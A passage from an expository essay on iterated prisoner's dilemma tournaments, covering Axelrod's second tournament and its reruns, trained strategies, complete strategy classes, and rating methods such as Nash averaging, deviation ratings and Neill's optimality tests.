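The list of entrants had changed. Thirty-nine of the 62 entries were nice, and most of those were also forgiving. Other entrants had foreseen this and written programs to exploit it. David Gladstein's Tester defects in the first round. If its opponent ever defects, Tester cooperates once and then plays Tit for Tat for the rest of the match. Otherwise it cooperates in rounds 2 and 3 and then defects in alternate rounds. Because Tester never defects twice in a row, Tit for Two Tats never retaliates and alternately earns 0 and 3, an average of 1.5 a round. Tester also exploited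 the revised versions of Downing, because they calculated that it was worth cooperating with an opponent that cooperated about half the time after they did.

Craig Feathers's Tranquilizer waits longer, cooperating for one or two dozen rounds before it first defects. It then defects more often if the opponent doesn't retaliate. As long as it averages at least 2.25 points a round, it never defects twice in a row or in more than a quarter of the rounds.

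Neither program did well. Tester came 46th and Tranquilizer 27th, because most opponents punished them at some point, and the punishment lost them more points than they gained from easygoing opponents. The most successful program of this kind was Paul Harrington's, which defects in round 37 and then increasingly often unless its opponent responds immediately to one of these defections. It came eighth and was the only program in the top fifteen that wasn't nice.

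### Five opponents that stood for sixty-three

Axelrod looked for a small group of opponents that could stand in for the whole field, and found that five would do. A program's average score T over all 63 opponents (the entries and Random) was close to

T = 120.0 + 0.202 S₆ + 0.198 S₃₀ + 0.110 S₃₅ + 0.072 S₄₆ + 0.086 S₂₇,

where S₆ is its score against the program that finished sixth, and so on. S₄₆ is the score against Tester and S₂₇ the score against Tranquilizer. Tit for Tat scored 453 against each of the first three, 452 against Tester and 446 against Tranquilizer, so the formula gives 422, about 13 points too low. Over the whole field, predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.979, which means that five matches accounted for 96% of the variation in scores.

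The first three of these opponents are nice, so every other nice program scored exactly 453 against each of them. Any difference the formula predicts between two nice programs therefore comes from their scores against Tester and Tranquilizer. Tit for Two Tats scored 225 points less than Tit for Tat against Tester and 56 less against Tranquilizer. Multiplied by the coefficients, these gaps come to about 16 and 5 points, or 21 of the 27 points by which it trailed Tit for Tat overall. (Tester was only one of 63 opponents, which would give it a weight of 0.016, but its coefficient is more than four times that because its scores also stand in for those of other programs.) The two tournaments thus led to opposite conclusions about forgiveness, mainly because some entrants in the second had written programs that exploit forgiving opponents.

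Axelrod also used the formula to estimate how different mixes of entrants would have changed the results. He made each of the five representatives in turn count five times as much, then did the same for the part of the scores that the formula leaves unexplained. Tit for Tat won five of these six hypothetical tournaments. It came second when the extra weight went to Revised State Transition, the program that placed 30th. The winner in that case was Robert Leyland's entry, which finished 49th in the actual tournament. Leyland's program cooperates at first and then tests how much it can defect without retaliation. Against Revised State Transition, it scored 90 points more than Tit for Tat did. By Axelrod's coefficients, it overtakes Tit for Tat when Revised State Transition has a little under four times its actual weight.

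The replays are decent evidence that Tit for Tat's win didn't depend on the exact proportions of the entrants. But they only reweight programs that people had already submitted, so they don't show how Tit for Tat would do against opponents that nobody thought of, or that nobody would bother to enter because they were sure to lose, such as a CooperateBot.

Tit for Tat's win also involved some luck. Many of the programs randomise, so Axelrod's result was only one of the possible outcomes. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code for all 63 programs to run on modern computers and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won 63% of the repetitions. Otto Borufsen's entry, which came third in 1980, won 31%. It plays much like Tit for Tat, but it can break out of a cycle of retaliation.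 It also checks every 25 rounds whether the opponent looks random or very uncooperative and, if so, switches to defection.

The 1980 runner-up, by Danny Champion, dropped to twelfth in the rerun. Knight and colleagues found a bug in its code that could carry a count over from one match to the next, but they can't tell whether this affected the original result. Axelrod's formula held up better. Refitted to the new scores with the same five opponents, it explains 95.7% of the variation. Knight and colleagues compare this with 0.979, which they report as the share Axelrod's original formula explained, but that figure is his correlation. The share explained is its square, 95.8%, which is almost identical to the new result.

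### Different rules for the same programs

Rapoport and colleagues kept the match scores of the first tournament but chose the winner differently. They split the 15 programs into three groups of five, sent the top scorer in each group to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit for Tat reached the final in 42% of these tournaments, more often than any other program, but won only 11%. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30% and Stein and Rapoport's won 25%.

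The kingmakers rarely reach the final, so it is mostly a contest among nice programs, whose scores are very close. If only the eight nice programs play, Stein and Rapoport's program scores 4,794 points over eight matches and Tit for Tat scores 4,790. The small edge comes from defecting at the very end of a match, which was possible only because everyone knew that the 200th round was the last. The two-stage format shows that Tit for Tat's lead depended on opponents that would not get through a qualifying round. It is weaker evidence that the programs that replaced Tit for Tat at the top would also do better in matches of unknown length.

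Rapoport and colleagues also object to ranking by points, since football leagues don't rank teams by goals scored. If matches won are counted instead, Tit for Tat comes last, because it can never outscore an opponent. But football teams want goals only in order to win, whereas players in the prisoner's dilemma are supposed to want the points themselves. The organiser of a small online competition in 2011 used two measures. He received 25 entries, containing 21 distinct strategies, and had them play matches of a hundred rounds. One contest was an ordinary round robin. In the other, programs multiplied according to their scores, and the one with the most copies after 100 generations won.

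The usual results all use payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and Rapoport and colleagues doubt that Tit for Tat would win with more extreme numbers. They cite an old experiment in which people played seven versions of the game and cooperated between 27% and 77% of the time, depending on the payoffs. People cooperated least when the payoffs were 50 for exploiting, 1 for mutual cooperation, −1 for mutual defection and −50 for being exploited. If the 50s were raised to 200, being exploited once would cancel the gains from a whole 200-round match of mutual cooperation. Rapoport and colleagues did not rerun the tournament with such payoffs, so this part of their case is a conjecture. Simulations by Tobias Kretz give it some support. He played complete sets of short-memory strategies against one another and found different winners for different payoffs.

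A tournament's rules also determine how much of the list one competitor may fill. A 2004 tournament let each competitor enter several programs, and many did, bringing the total to 223. A team from the University of Southampton entered a large group of programs that recognised one another by an agreed sequence of opening moves. Most of them then let a chosen member of the group exploit them, and they defected against outsiders. Programs from the team finished at the top.

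If 20 of 223 opponents are helpers, and each gives the chosen program nearly 5 points a round instead of 3, the program's average rises by about 40/223, or 0.18 points a round. That is more than the 0.135 points a round that separated first place from fifteenth in the rerun of Axelrod's second tournament. A program with enough helpers can therefore win without playing any better than its rivals against ordinary opponents, although the helpers themselves finish near the bottom.

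### Programs trained on their opponents

Axelrod's entrants had to guess which strategies they would face. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) instead had a computer search for programs that do well against a known set of opponents, the strategies in the Axelrod-Python library.

The most successful program that Harper and colleagues trained is a lookup table. It has a fixed reply for each of the 64 possible combinations of six moves, which are the opponent's first two and both players' last two. They found good replies with an evolutionary algorithm. With its standard settings, the algorithm starts with 40 candidate tables and scores each one over many matches against the training opponents. It keeps the best ten, fills the other places with altered and recombined copies, and repeats this for 500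 generations. They trained other kinds of program the same way, including small neural networks and finite state machines (programs that move between a few internal states, each with its own rule for the next move). For tables of probabilities instead of fixed moves, they used a particle swarm, in which a group of candidates moves towards the best settings found so far.

The next tournament had 176 strategies and matches of 200 rounds, and it was repeated 50,000 times. Trained programs took the first eleven places. The lookup table came first, with an average of 2.955 points a round, and Tit for Tat never won.

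The rankings changed when each move had a 5% chance of being switched to its opposite. Desired Belief Strategy, a hand-written program that models its opponent and allows for errors, came first with a score of 2.573. Two programs that had trained with errors followed, at 2.534 and 2.515, and the lookup table dropped out of the top fifteen. Desired Belief Strategy did not come first when there were no errors or when the error rate was 1%.

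In tournaments without errors, the leading programs never defect first, so they don't exploit CooperateBot and don't meet Binmore's standard. But CooperateBot is only one of 176 opponents, and Harper and colleagues note that several of the training opponents retaliate harshly, so in this field it makes sense not to probe by defecting.

The trained programs gain their advantage against opponents that defect first and then turn out to be weak. One of them, like Tit for Tat, remembers only the previous round. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, cooperates 52% of the time after its opponent exploits it and 12% of the time after mutual defection, and never cooperates after exploiting its opponent, whereas Tit for Tat would then cooperate again. Against Random, the trained program averages about 2.70 points a round in the long run, while Tit for Tat gets 2.25. But it sometimes cooperates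 with DefectBot, so it gets about 0.80 a round there instead of 1. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how many opponents resemble Random and how many resemble DefectBot.

The word "dominant" in the paper's title overstates the results. Harper and colleagues rank the programs by their averages over one field of opponents, not by their results against each one. They also trained the programs on a subset of the strategies that later served as opponents in the test. The overlap isn't total, since most of the training used an earlier version of the library, which lacked Desired Belief Strategy and several others. But good results in such a test mostly show that the training worked. Harper and colleagues acknowledge that the best settings depend on the pool of opponents.

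### New opponents for both champions

The 2025 study by Knight and colleagues is a better test because it runs the trained programs and Axelrod's entrants against each other's opponents. In one experiment, all 63 of the old Fortran programs played in a tournament with 209 strategies from the library. The trained lookup table came first again, with 2.802 points a round, so its success wasn't confined to the opponents of 2017. The highest of Axelrod's programs was Borufsen's, in 16th place, and Tit for Tat finished below it.

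The other experiment starts from Axelrod's 63 programs and imagines that he had received one more entry, trying each of the 209 library strategies in turn. None of the newcomers won, not even the trained lookup table. Tit for Tat came first in 177 of the 209 tournaments, Borufsen's program in 31, and the entry by Graaskamp and Katzen in one. Knight and colleagues went on to try every possible pair, triple and group of four newcomers, about 79 million tournaments in all:

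| Extra entrants | Won by Tit for Tat | Won by Borufsen | Won by a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| 2 | 72% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 61% | 37% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 75% | 22% | 1.8% |

Other programs from the original field account for the small remainders. It isn't clear why Tit for Tat's share falls and then recovers. A program that wins a field of 272 can still fail to win a field of 64 in which the other 63 programs come from 1980.

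A likely reason is that there was less to exploit in 1980. Programs cooperated in 75% of their moves in the rerun of Axelrod's tournament, compared with 63% in the field of 272. Many of Axelrod's entrants knew from earlier publicity that Tit for Tat had won before, and they wrote programs that would get along with it.

Small errors are enough to change the rankings. When Knight and colleagues reran the 1980 field with a 1% chance of a move going wrong, Tit for Tat did worse than Borufsen's program, which came tenth. Knight and colleagues point out that this is a little unfair to the entrants, since many would have planned for errors if the rules had mentioned them. Some of the more elaborate programs from 1980 did better with errors than they had originally. In the field of 272, the best of them came fifth with 1% errors and third with 5%.

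In *Properties of winning iterated prisoner's dilemma strategies* (2024), Glynatsi, Knight and Harper studied 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments with varying entrants and conditions to see what the winners had in common. They found no strategy that did well throughout. Like Axelrod, they recommend reciprocating both cooperation and defection, and being nice if there are no errors. But they also recommend being a little envious, which Axelrod had warned against, and they see nothing wrong with being clever. Their most distinctive finding is that successful strategies tended to cooperate about as often as the rest of the field.

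That last piece of advice fits some of the 2025 results better than others. Without errors, the winners cooperated more than the average program, 92% of the time against 75% in the 1980 field and 76% against 63% in the field of 272. With 1% errors in the 1980 field, the winner cooperated less than average, 61% of the time against 65%. A high cooperation rate may also be a result of success rather than its cause. Tit for Tat copies its opponent, so its own rate is nearly the rate at which others cooperate with it. In the error-free 1980 field, programs cooperated 75% of the time on average but 92% of the time with Tit for Tat. With 1% errors, Tit for Tat's figure fell to 70%, only five points above the field's average.

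## How should scores against different opponents be combined?

A table of match scores doesn't determine a winner until somebody chooses a rule for turning each row into a single number. Even with a fixed list of entrants, different rules put different strategies first. Suppose CooperateBot, DefectBot, Tit for Tat, Grim and the prober (which defects once and exploits opponents that don't retaliate) each play one match of 100 rounds against each of the other four:

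| Strategy | Won | Drawn | Lost | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 4 | 0 | 0 | 816 |
| Prober | 1 | 1 | 2 | 997 |
| Grim | 1 | 2 | 1 | 806 |
| Tit for Tat | 0 | 3 | 1 | 998 |
| CooperateBot | 0 | 2 | 2 | 603 |

DefectBot wins every match, and Tit for Tat wins none but has the most points. No opponent can outscore DefectBot, because in each round it earns either 5 against 0 or 1 against 1. Tit for Tat can never outscore any opponent, and it finishes every match either level or 5 points behind.

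Mathieu and Delahaye (2017), in *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, dismiss win counts because DefectBot never loses a match, so playing well has to mean earning points. One can also object that counting wins changes the game. If only the difference between the two scores matters, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both worth 0, and there is no longer a dilemma.

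### Duplicate entries

Adding up points in a round robin gives every entrant the same weight, so the result depends on how many similar programs people happen to submit. In a field of one CooperateBot, one DefectBot and one Tit for Tat, where each also plays its own copy, DefectBot's long-run average payoffs add up to 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 and Tit for Tat's to 3 + 1 + 3 = 7. Adding a second CooperateBot puts DefectBot ahead 12 to 10, while adding a second Tit for Tat instead puts Tit for Tat ahead 10 to 8.

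An organiser could delete exact copies, but near copies are harder to deal with. Tit for Tat, Grim and Pavlov have different rules, but a field with all three gives the same test three times to any strategy that never defects first.

### Entering every strategy of a given memory

Mathieu and Delahaye try to avoid hand-picked fields by using what they call complete classes. Their class memory(X, Y) contains every strategy without randomness that looks only at its own last X moves and its opponent's last Y. Such a strategy needs a fixed opening of max(X, Y) moves and a reply to each of the 2^(X+Y) possible recent histories. The number of strategies in the class is therefore

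2^max(X,Y) × 2^(2^(X+Y)).

This gives 32 strategies for memory(1,1), 1,024 each for memory(1,2) and memory(2,1), and 262,144 for memory(2,2), far more than the about 6,000 their software could handle.

Each strategy played 1,000 rounds against every strategy in its field, including itself. Mathieu and Delahaye ranked the strategies by total points and by an evolutionary competition, which started with 100 copies of each and let them multiply in proportion to their scores. In memory(1,1), DefectBot won on points but did not keep its lead in the evolutionary competition, where Grim, Tit for Tat and Pavlov did well.

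The evolutionary winner in memory(1,2) cooperates twice and then plays Pavlov, except that it doesn't return to cooperation if its opponent has defected twice in a row. This led Mathieu and Delahaye to a simpler strategy that plays Tit for Tat until the opponent defects twice in a row and then defects for ever. They also tried a version of Grim that starts by cooperating twice.

Mathieu and Delahaye put these strategies in a field of 5,021 to see whether they did well outside the classes that had inspired them. The field had 21 named strategies and 1,250 drawn at random from each of memory(2,2), memory(3,3), memory(4,4) and memory(5,5). Over twenty repetitions, the softened Grim, the Tit for Tat–Grim hybrid and the memory(1,2) winner took the first three places on average. Gradual, which answers its opponent's nth defection with n defections and then two cooperations, came fourth. Mathieu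 and Delahaye place Tit for Tat seventh in their final ranking and conclude that it is not severe enough and that Grim is slightly too severe.

Winning in a large class did not always mean that a strategy would do well elsewhere. The winner of memory(2,1), which opens with a defection and exploits opponents that keep cooperating, also won when Mathieu and Delahaye combined memory(1,2) and memory(2,1) into a field of 2,048. But it came only 16th in a mixed field of 66. They had expected a strategy that does well in a larger class to be more likely to be robust, and this one is a fairly clear exception.

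Kretz (2011), in *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Complete Memory-Size-Three Strategies*, also ran complete classes, with 17 different sets of payoffs. He recorded which strategy had the highest total, then held an elimination contest using the same match results. In each round of it he removed every strategy with a below-average score and rescored the rest against one another, until one remained or all the survivors were tied. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and with strategies also playing their own copies, long matches gave these results:

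| Own / opponent's moves remembered | Strategies | Highest total | Survivors of the elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 | 8 | DefectBot | DefectBot |
| 1 / 1 | 32 | DefectBot | Tit for Tat and Grim |
| 0 / 2 | 128 | one that normally cooperates only if the opponent has just defected after cooperating | a variant that opens with a defection |
| 1 / 2 | 8,192 | four that open with two defections | 23, including Tit for Tat |
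| 0 / 3 | 32,768 | one that opens with three defections | 74, including Tit for Tat |

Tit for Tat is among the survivors in three of the five classes and never has the highest total. The survivor in the class of 128 isn't even good at cooperating with itself, since two copies alternate between mutual defection and mutual cooperation and average 2 points a round. (Kretz treats the results for the largest class as preliminary.)

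Payoffs also matter. In the class of eight with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, Tit for Tat wins the elimination if strategies play their own copies, and DefectBot wins if they don't. Mathieu and Delahaye found almost no change in their ranking when they replaced payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 with 2, 1, 0 and 0. Kretz's 17 sets of payoffs are the better test, because 2, 1, 0 and 0 is only one alternative, and an odd one in which a player scores 0 both when exploited and when both players defect.

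### The bias that remains

An experimenter who uses a complete class doesn't have to choose individual opponents, but still has to choose the class. The classes above exclude all strategies that randomise. They also exclude Gradual, which has to count defections over the whole match, so Mathieu and Delahaye had to add it by hand.

A complete class can still contain duplicates. Mathieu and Delahaye note that DefectBot appears four times in memory(1,1). DefectBot never uses its replies to rounds in which it cooperated, but the class lists every combination of those replies separately. CooperateBot appears four times for the corresponding reason, so the 32 entries contain only 26 different strategies. The weights also depend on the counting convention. For a memory of one own move and two of the opponent's, Kretz counts 8,192 strategies where Mathieu and Delahaye count 1,024, because he lets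 the second move depend on the first round.

Mathieu and Delahaye say that removing the duplicates makes very little difference, which is easy to check for memory(1,1). Against all 32 entries, DefectBot averages exactly 3 points a round in the long run and Tit for Tat averages about 2.35. If each of the 26 different strategies counts once, DefectBot still averages 3 and Tit for Tat rises to about 2.43.

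A more serious bias comes from giving every possible rule equal weight. If the class contains every non-random strategy for a match of fixed length, with no limit on memory, then after any history, exactly half of the strategies that could have produced it cooperate next. As many opponents reward a defection as punish it. A player facing an opponent drawn from this class may as well be facing Random, and the best it can do is always defect.

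A short memory reduces this effect, because an opponent must respond the same way each time it meets the same situation, and a player can exploit that. But many members of the class still reward defection or ignore it. DefectBot's high totals in the smallest classes are therefore weak evidence of how it would do against opponents designed to play well. Elimination and evolution partly correct for this by removing the weak players, but they add their own assumptions.

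### Judging by the worst case

Another approach is to judge a strategy by its worst result, without using weights. The lowest payoff is not a useful measure here, because no strategy can earn more than 1 a round against DefectBot. With CooperateBot, DefectBot, Tit for Tat and Grim as the opponents, DefectBot, Tit for Tat and the prober all have a lowest payoff of 1.

Regret is more informative. A strategy's regret against an opponent is the shortfall from the best response to that opponent:

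regret(X, Y) = (the most that any strategy can earn against Y) − w(X | Y).

In long-run average payoffs, the best responses earn 5 against CooperateBot, 1 against DefectBot, and 3 against both Tit for Tat and Grim. Subtracting each strategy's own payoffs gives:

| Regret of | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Tit for Tat | Grim | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
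| Tit for Tat | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Prober | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Prober or Tit for Tat, by coin toss | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All four fixed strategies have a maximum regret of 2, although they fail against different opponents. A player who tosses a coin before the match, and plays the prober on heads and Tit for Tat on tails, has an expected regret of 1 against each of CooperateBot and Grim.

Any strategy's shortfalls against CooperateBot and Grim add up to at least 2, even if the strategy randomises, so no strategy can keep both below 1. The larger shortfall can equal 1 only if the strategy has a 50% chance of ever defecting first.

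Adding a copy of an opponent doesn't affect this rule, because a second CooperateBot can't change the maximum. Adding some new opponents doesn't change the result either. Against Pavlov, Random and a Tit for Tat that opens with a defection, the coin-tossing player's regrets are 0.5, about 0.66 and 0.25, all below 1.

An opponent that punishes cooperation can raise the maximum, however. Suppose it cooperates until the player first cooperates, then defects for ever. Constant defection earns 5 a round against it, but Tit for Tat and the prober both cooperate early on and then earn only 1, a regret of 4. Adding this one opponent is enough to change which strategy has the lowest maximum regret, however unlikely a player is to meet it. Similarly, a player who has good reason to think that CooperateBots outnumber Grims by a hundred to one should probe, but under the rule would still toss a coin.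 The rule makes most sense for someone who has no idea how common each opponent is.

### Letting an equilibrium choose the weights

The worst-case rule implicitly weights the opponents. The weights come from an equilibrium between the player and an adversary who picks the opponent to make the player's regret as high as possible. The adversary's best choice is CooperateBot half the time and Grim the other half, because every strategy then has an expected regret of at least 1.

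Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, use equilibrium weights to make ratings immune to duplicates. They call the method Nash averaging and developed it to compare machine-learning agents. For agents that play each other, it works as follows:

1. Make a table of how strongly each agent tends to beat each other agent. (Balduzzi and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds of winning.)
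2. Treat the table as a game between two players who each choose an agent, or a probability for each agent. One player's gain is the other's loss.
3. Find the equilibrium, which is a mixture of agents that no other choice beats on average. If there are several, take the one that spreads its probabilities most evenly.
4. Rate each agent by its average result against that mixture.

In their example, agent A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Each gets a weight of one third and a rating of 0. If someone adds a copy of C, the two copies share C's third, and all ratings stay at 0. A plain average would give A −1.15 and B +1.15, only because the added copy beats A and loses to B.

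The prisoner's dilemma doesn't fit this form, because both players can gain at once. If the table records wins, DefectBot beats every other strategy. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) notes that the equilibrium then puts all its weight on the unbeaten entrant. DefectBot therefore comes first, and the other four strategies in the opening table tie for last.

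Balduzzi and colleagues have another version, for agents that perform tasks, in which one side chooses the agents and the other chooses the hardest tasks. We can apply it here by treating opponents as tasks and using points as the scores. But DefectBot is the hardest opponent, so it gets all the weight. CooperateBot then scores 0, and every other strategy ties at 1. Strategies get no credit for cooperating with Tit for Tat or for exploiting CooperateBot.

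When Balduzzi and colleagues apply their method to 20 agents and 54 Atari games, they first rescale the scores in each game to run from 0 to 1. Doing the same here puts half the weight on CooperateBot and half on Grim, as with regret, and all five strategies tie at one half. Tit for Tat does at least as well as CooperateBot against every opponent and better against DefectBot and the prober, but it only ties with CooperateBot because DefectBot and the prober now have no weight.

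Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that an adversarial view isn't always appropriate, and leave open whether other methods could ignore duplicates too. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, explain that it was hard to move beyond games with directly opposed interests because other games can have many equilibria that give different ratings. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, everyone playing Tit for Tat is an equilibrium, and DefectBot scores 2 points less than Tit for Tat against it. But everyone playing DefectBot is also an equilibrium, where the two strategies score the same. Liu and colleagues choose among equilibria with a measure of evenness that counts similar strategies as one, then rate each strategy by its regret at the chosen equilibrium.

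*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents what it describes as the first rating unaffected by copies of a strategy in games of any kind, with any number of players. The rating uses coarse correlated equilibria, in which a referee draws a pair of strategies from a known distribution and assigns one to each player, and neither player could expect to do better by refusing beforehand and committing to a fixed strategy. A strategy's rating is a player's average gain from committing to it, which is never more than 0. The algorithm looks for the equilibrium distribution that makes the highest of these gains as low as possible, fixes the ratings this determines, and repeats the process for the remaining strategies.

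For these five strategies, the answer can be worked out by hand. The referee has both players use Grim one third of the time. Otherwise, one plays DefectBot and the other CooperateBot, and each player is equally likely to get either role. A player who accepts earns 3, 5 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 8/3. A player who commits to Tit for Tat instead faces Grim, CooperateBot or DefectBot equally often and averages 7/3, so Tit for Tat's rating is 7/3 − 8/3 = −1/3. Grim, DefectBot and the prober also average 7/3, and CooperateBot averages 2.

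| Method | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Tit for Tat | Grim | Prober |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash averaging, wins (+1) and losses (−1) | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Nash averaging, points | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nash averaging, rescaled points | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Deviation rating | −⅔ | −⅓ | −⅓ | −⅓ | −⅓ |

So the new method handles the payoffs properly but still ties DefectBot with Tit for Tat. Marris and colleagues regard such ties as a virtue when several strategies are each best at something. That argument is more convincing for Tit for Tat and the prober than for DefectBot, because the prober scores at least as well as DefectBot against every opponent in the set.

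Two papers from 2026 extend the approach in other directions. *Nash without Numbers* computes equilibria from grades instead of numerical payoffs, though its example with Atari agents still lets an adversary choose the tasks. *Game Arena* ranks pairs of language models in the team game Werewolf. A rating based on a zero-sum equilibrium sorted the 28 pairs into only six groups, so the study used cooperative game theory instead, which deals with what players can achieve together.

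The choice of rule doesn't always matter much. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a contest in which 25 teams entered agents to play in situations where their interests partly conflicted. Four ranking methods, including one based on a zero-sum equilibrium, produced the same top three among the six finalists.

Ignoring copies also has a drawback. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, point out that if copies of a task make no difference, an evaluator can't use them to give an important task more weight. The same applies to opponents. A good rating should disregard the extra copies if a field contains nine CooperateBots only because one person submitted nine, but it should count them if there are nine because most of the players one will actually meet are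 CooperateBots.

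## Which tests should a good strategy pass against the standard opponents?

An evaluator can pick a few revealing opponents and require a strategy to do well against each, instead of weighting a long list of opponents. Neill does this to look for the best strategy for a player that knows nothing about its opponents beforehand.

In his view, cooperating is worthwhile only if it makes the opponent clearly more likely to cooperate later. A good strategy should therefore defect against CooperateBot and DefectBot, and cooperate with opponents that reward cooperation and punish defection. He uses a copy of the strategy itself to represent these opponents in his tests, because errors ruin Tit for Tat.

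### Three properties, partial and total

Each of Neill's three properties has a partial and a total form. The numbers in brackets are for play without errors, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Property | Partial | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Self-cooperating | earns more against its copy than two DefectBots earn (over 1) | earns as much as two CooperateBots do (3) |
| C-exploiting | earns more against CooperateBot than another CooperateBot would (over 3) | earns as much as DefectBot would (5) |
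| D-unexploitable | earns more against DefectBot than CooperateBot would (over 0) | earns as much as another DefectBot would (1) |

Neill rescales each result so that the bottom of the range is 0 and the top is 1, and calls the three numbers p_S (for the copy), p_C and p_D. For example, Pavlov earns 0.5 against DefectBot, so its p_D is ½.

The partial forms are so weak that Random has all three properties, earning 2.25 against its copy, 4 against CooperateBot and 0.5 against DefectBot. Neill's actual standards are stricter. A strategy is strongly optimal if p_S = 1, p_D = 1 and p_C is above 0. It is weakly optimal if p_D = 1, p_S is above 0 and p_C is high enough compared with p_S. With the usual payoffs, p_C has to exceed ⅔(1 − p_S), which ensures that a CooperateBot playing against the strategy earns less than the strategy's own copy would. Both standards are based on evolution. A strategy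 that meets either one can take over a population of DefectBots and then keep out DefectBots and CooperateBots.

The match against a copy is the weak point of these tests, because a strategy can recognise its copy by a sort of password and cooperate with no one else. Handshake, a strategy in the Axelrod-Python library, cooperates in the first round and defects in the second. If its opponent did the same, it cooperates from then on, and otherwise it always defects. It earns 3, 5 and 1 in the three matches, which are full marks. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament of 204 strategies in which Handshake came last.

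Passwords do have a use in evolution. Knight, Harper and colleagues compared 164 strategies in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (2018) and found that the best at resisting invasion used passwords. But passing Neill's tests doesn't guarantee a high score against mixed opponents. Neill insists that criteria like his are useless unless simulations show that the strategies meeting them do well.

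### Taking turns, with errors

Neill applies his tests to an alternating version of the game, in which the players move in turn. It fits cases such as vampire bats sharing food, where only the bat that has fed has a choice to make. Each move after the first counts as a full round together with the opponent's previous move. Each move also has a small probability e of coming out as its opposite. In the simplest case the match is endless and e is close to zero, and the familiar strategies then get these results:

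| Strategy | Copy (p_S) | CooperateBot (p_C) | DefectBot (p_D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Pavlov | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Firm But Fair | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Firm Pavlov | 1 | ⅓ | 1 |

When players take turns moving, one error sends two Tit for Tats into mutual defection until another error gets them out, so they spend half the match in mutual defection. An error between two Pavlovs starts a six-move cycle in which they exploit each other in turn. Firm But Fair, which cooperates except after being exploited, recovers quickly from errors when playing a copy of itself. But it cooperates again after every mutual defection, so DefectBot exploits it half the time.

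Any strategy that remembers only its own and its opponent's last moves faces the same conflict, even without errors. To earn the full 1 point per round against DefectBot, it must never cooperate after mutual defection and must at least sometimes defect after being exploited. Any defection between two copies can then trap them in mutual defection forever. They avoid this only if they never defect first, but then they don't exploit CooperateBot either. Neill proves that with errors such a strategy can't even be weakly optimal.

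Remembering one more move is enough. The simplest Firm Pavlov copies the opponent's last move, like Tit for Tat, except when it has just defected against an opponent that had cooperated. In that case, it keeps defecting if the opponent goes on cooperating, and cooperates if the opponent retaliates.

Firm Pavlov exploits CooperateBot for ⅓ of the match because exploitation is twice as likely to end in a given round as it is to start. While both sides are cooperating, only an error by Firm Pavlov starts it, but once it has started, an error by either side ends it. When Firm Pavlov plays its copy, it takes two errors close together to put them into lasting mutual defection and only one to get them out, so they spend almost no time in that state when errors are rare.

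A strategy with finite memory can't avoid some risk of getting stuck. Suppose every move it remembers is a defection. If it has any chance of cooperating at that point, DefectBot can exploit it now and then. If it has none, a long enough run of errors can lock two copies into mutual defection.

### Do strategies that pass also win?

Neill ran four tournaments of 63 strategies, with error rates of 1% and 5% and a temptation payoff of 4 or 5. Versions of Firm Pavlov that remember five moves won all four. These wins are less impressive because 56 of the 63 entrants were variants of Firm Pavlov or Firm But Fair.

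A better test put 29 of these variants, one at a time, into a field of nine other strategies, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, Random, Tit for Tat and Pavlov. All but one won. The winners included 15 of the 16 Firm But Fair strategies, which don't exploit CooperateBot. Neill concludes that exploiting CooperateBot is essential for success in a round robin, but in this test it wasn't necessary for winning. It evidently did help, since Firm Pavlov, which exploits CooperateBot, won by larger margins.

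To judge strategies under evolution, Neill uses a measure he calls dominance, which is unrelated to dominance in the usual sense. He imagines mixing two populations and letting the higher-scoring strategy grow. A strategy's dominance is 1 if it takes over from any starting share and 0 if its rival does. If the two settle into a stable mixture, its dominance is its share of that mixture. If the outcome depends on the starting shares, its dominance is higher the smaller the share it needs to take over.

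With a temptation payoff of 4 and 1% errors, the simplest Firm Pavlov had the highest average dominance, 0.938, among all 256 non-random strategies that remember three moves. It also came first in a larger set of 6,561, which included strategies that make some of their choices by coin flip. With the usual payoff of 5, it again led the 256 but came eighth among the 6,561. A harsher variant won that larger set. It defects half the time when an opponent it has been punishing returns to cooperation. These averages weight every possible rule equally, so they have the same bias as Mathieu and Delahaye's complete classes.

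Neill also let strategies change in small steps, each towards whatever earned more against the current population. Firm Pavlov gradually lost its tendency to exploit CooperateBot, which earns nothing when all the players retaliate, and became a Firm But Fair strategy.

### When both players move at once

The usual simultaneous game gives different results. The table shows long-run payoffs per round when errors are rare but the match is long enough to include many of them. The values follow from the strategies' rules and don't come from a published table.

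| Strategy | Own copy | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 5 | 1 |
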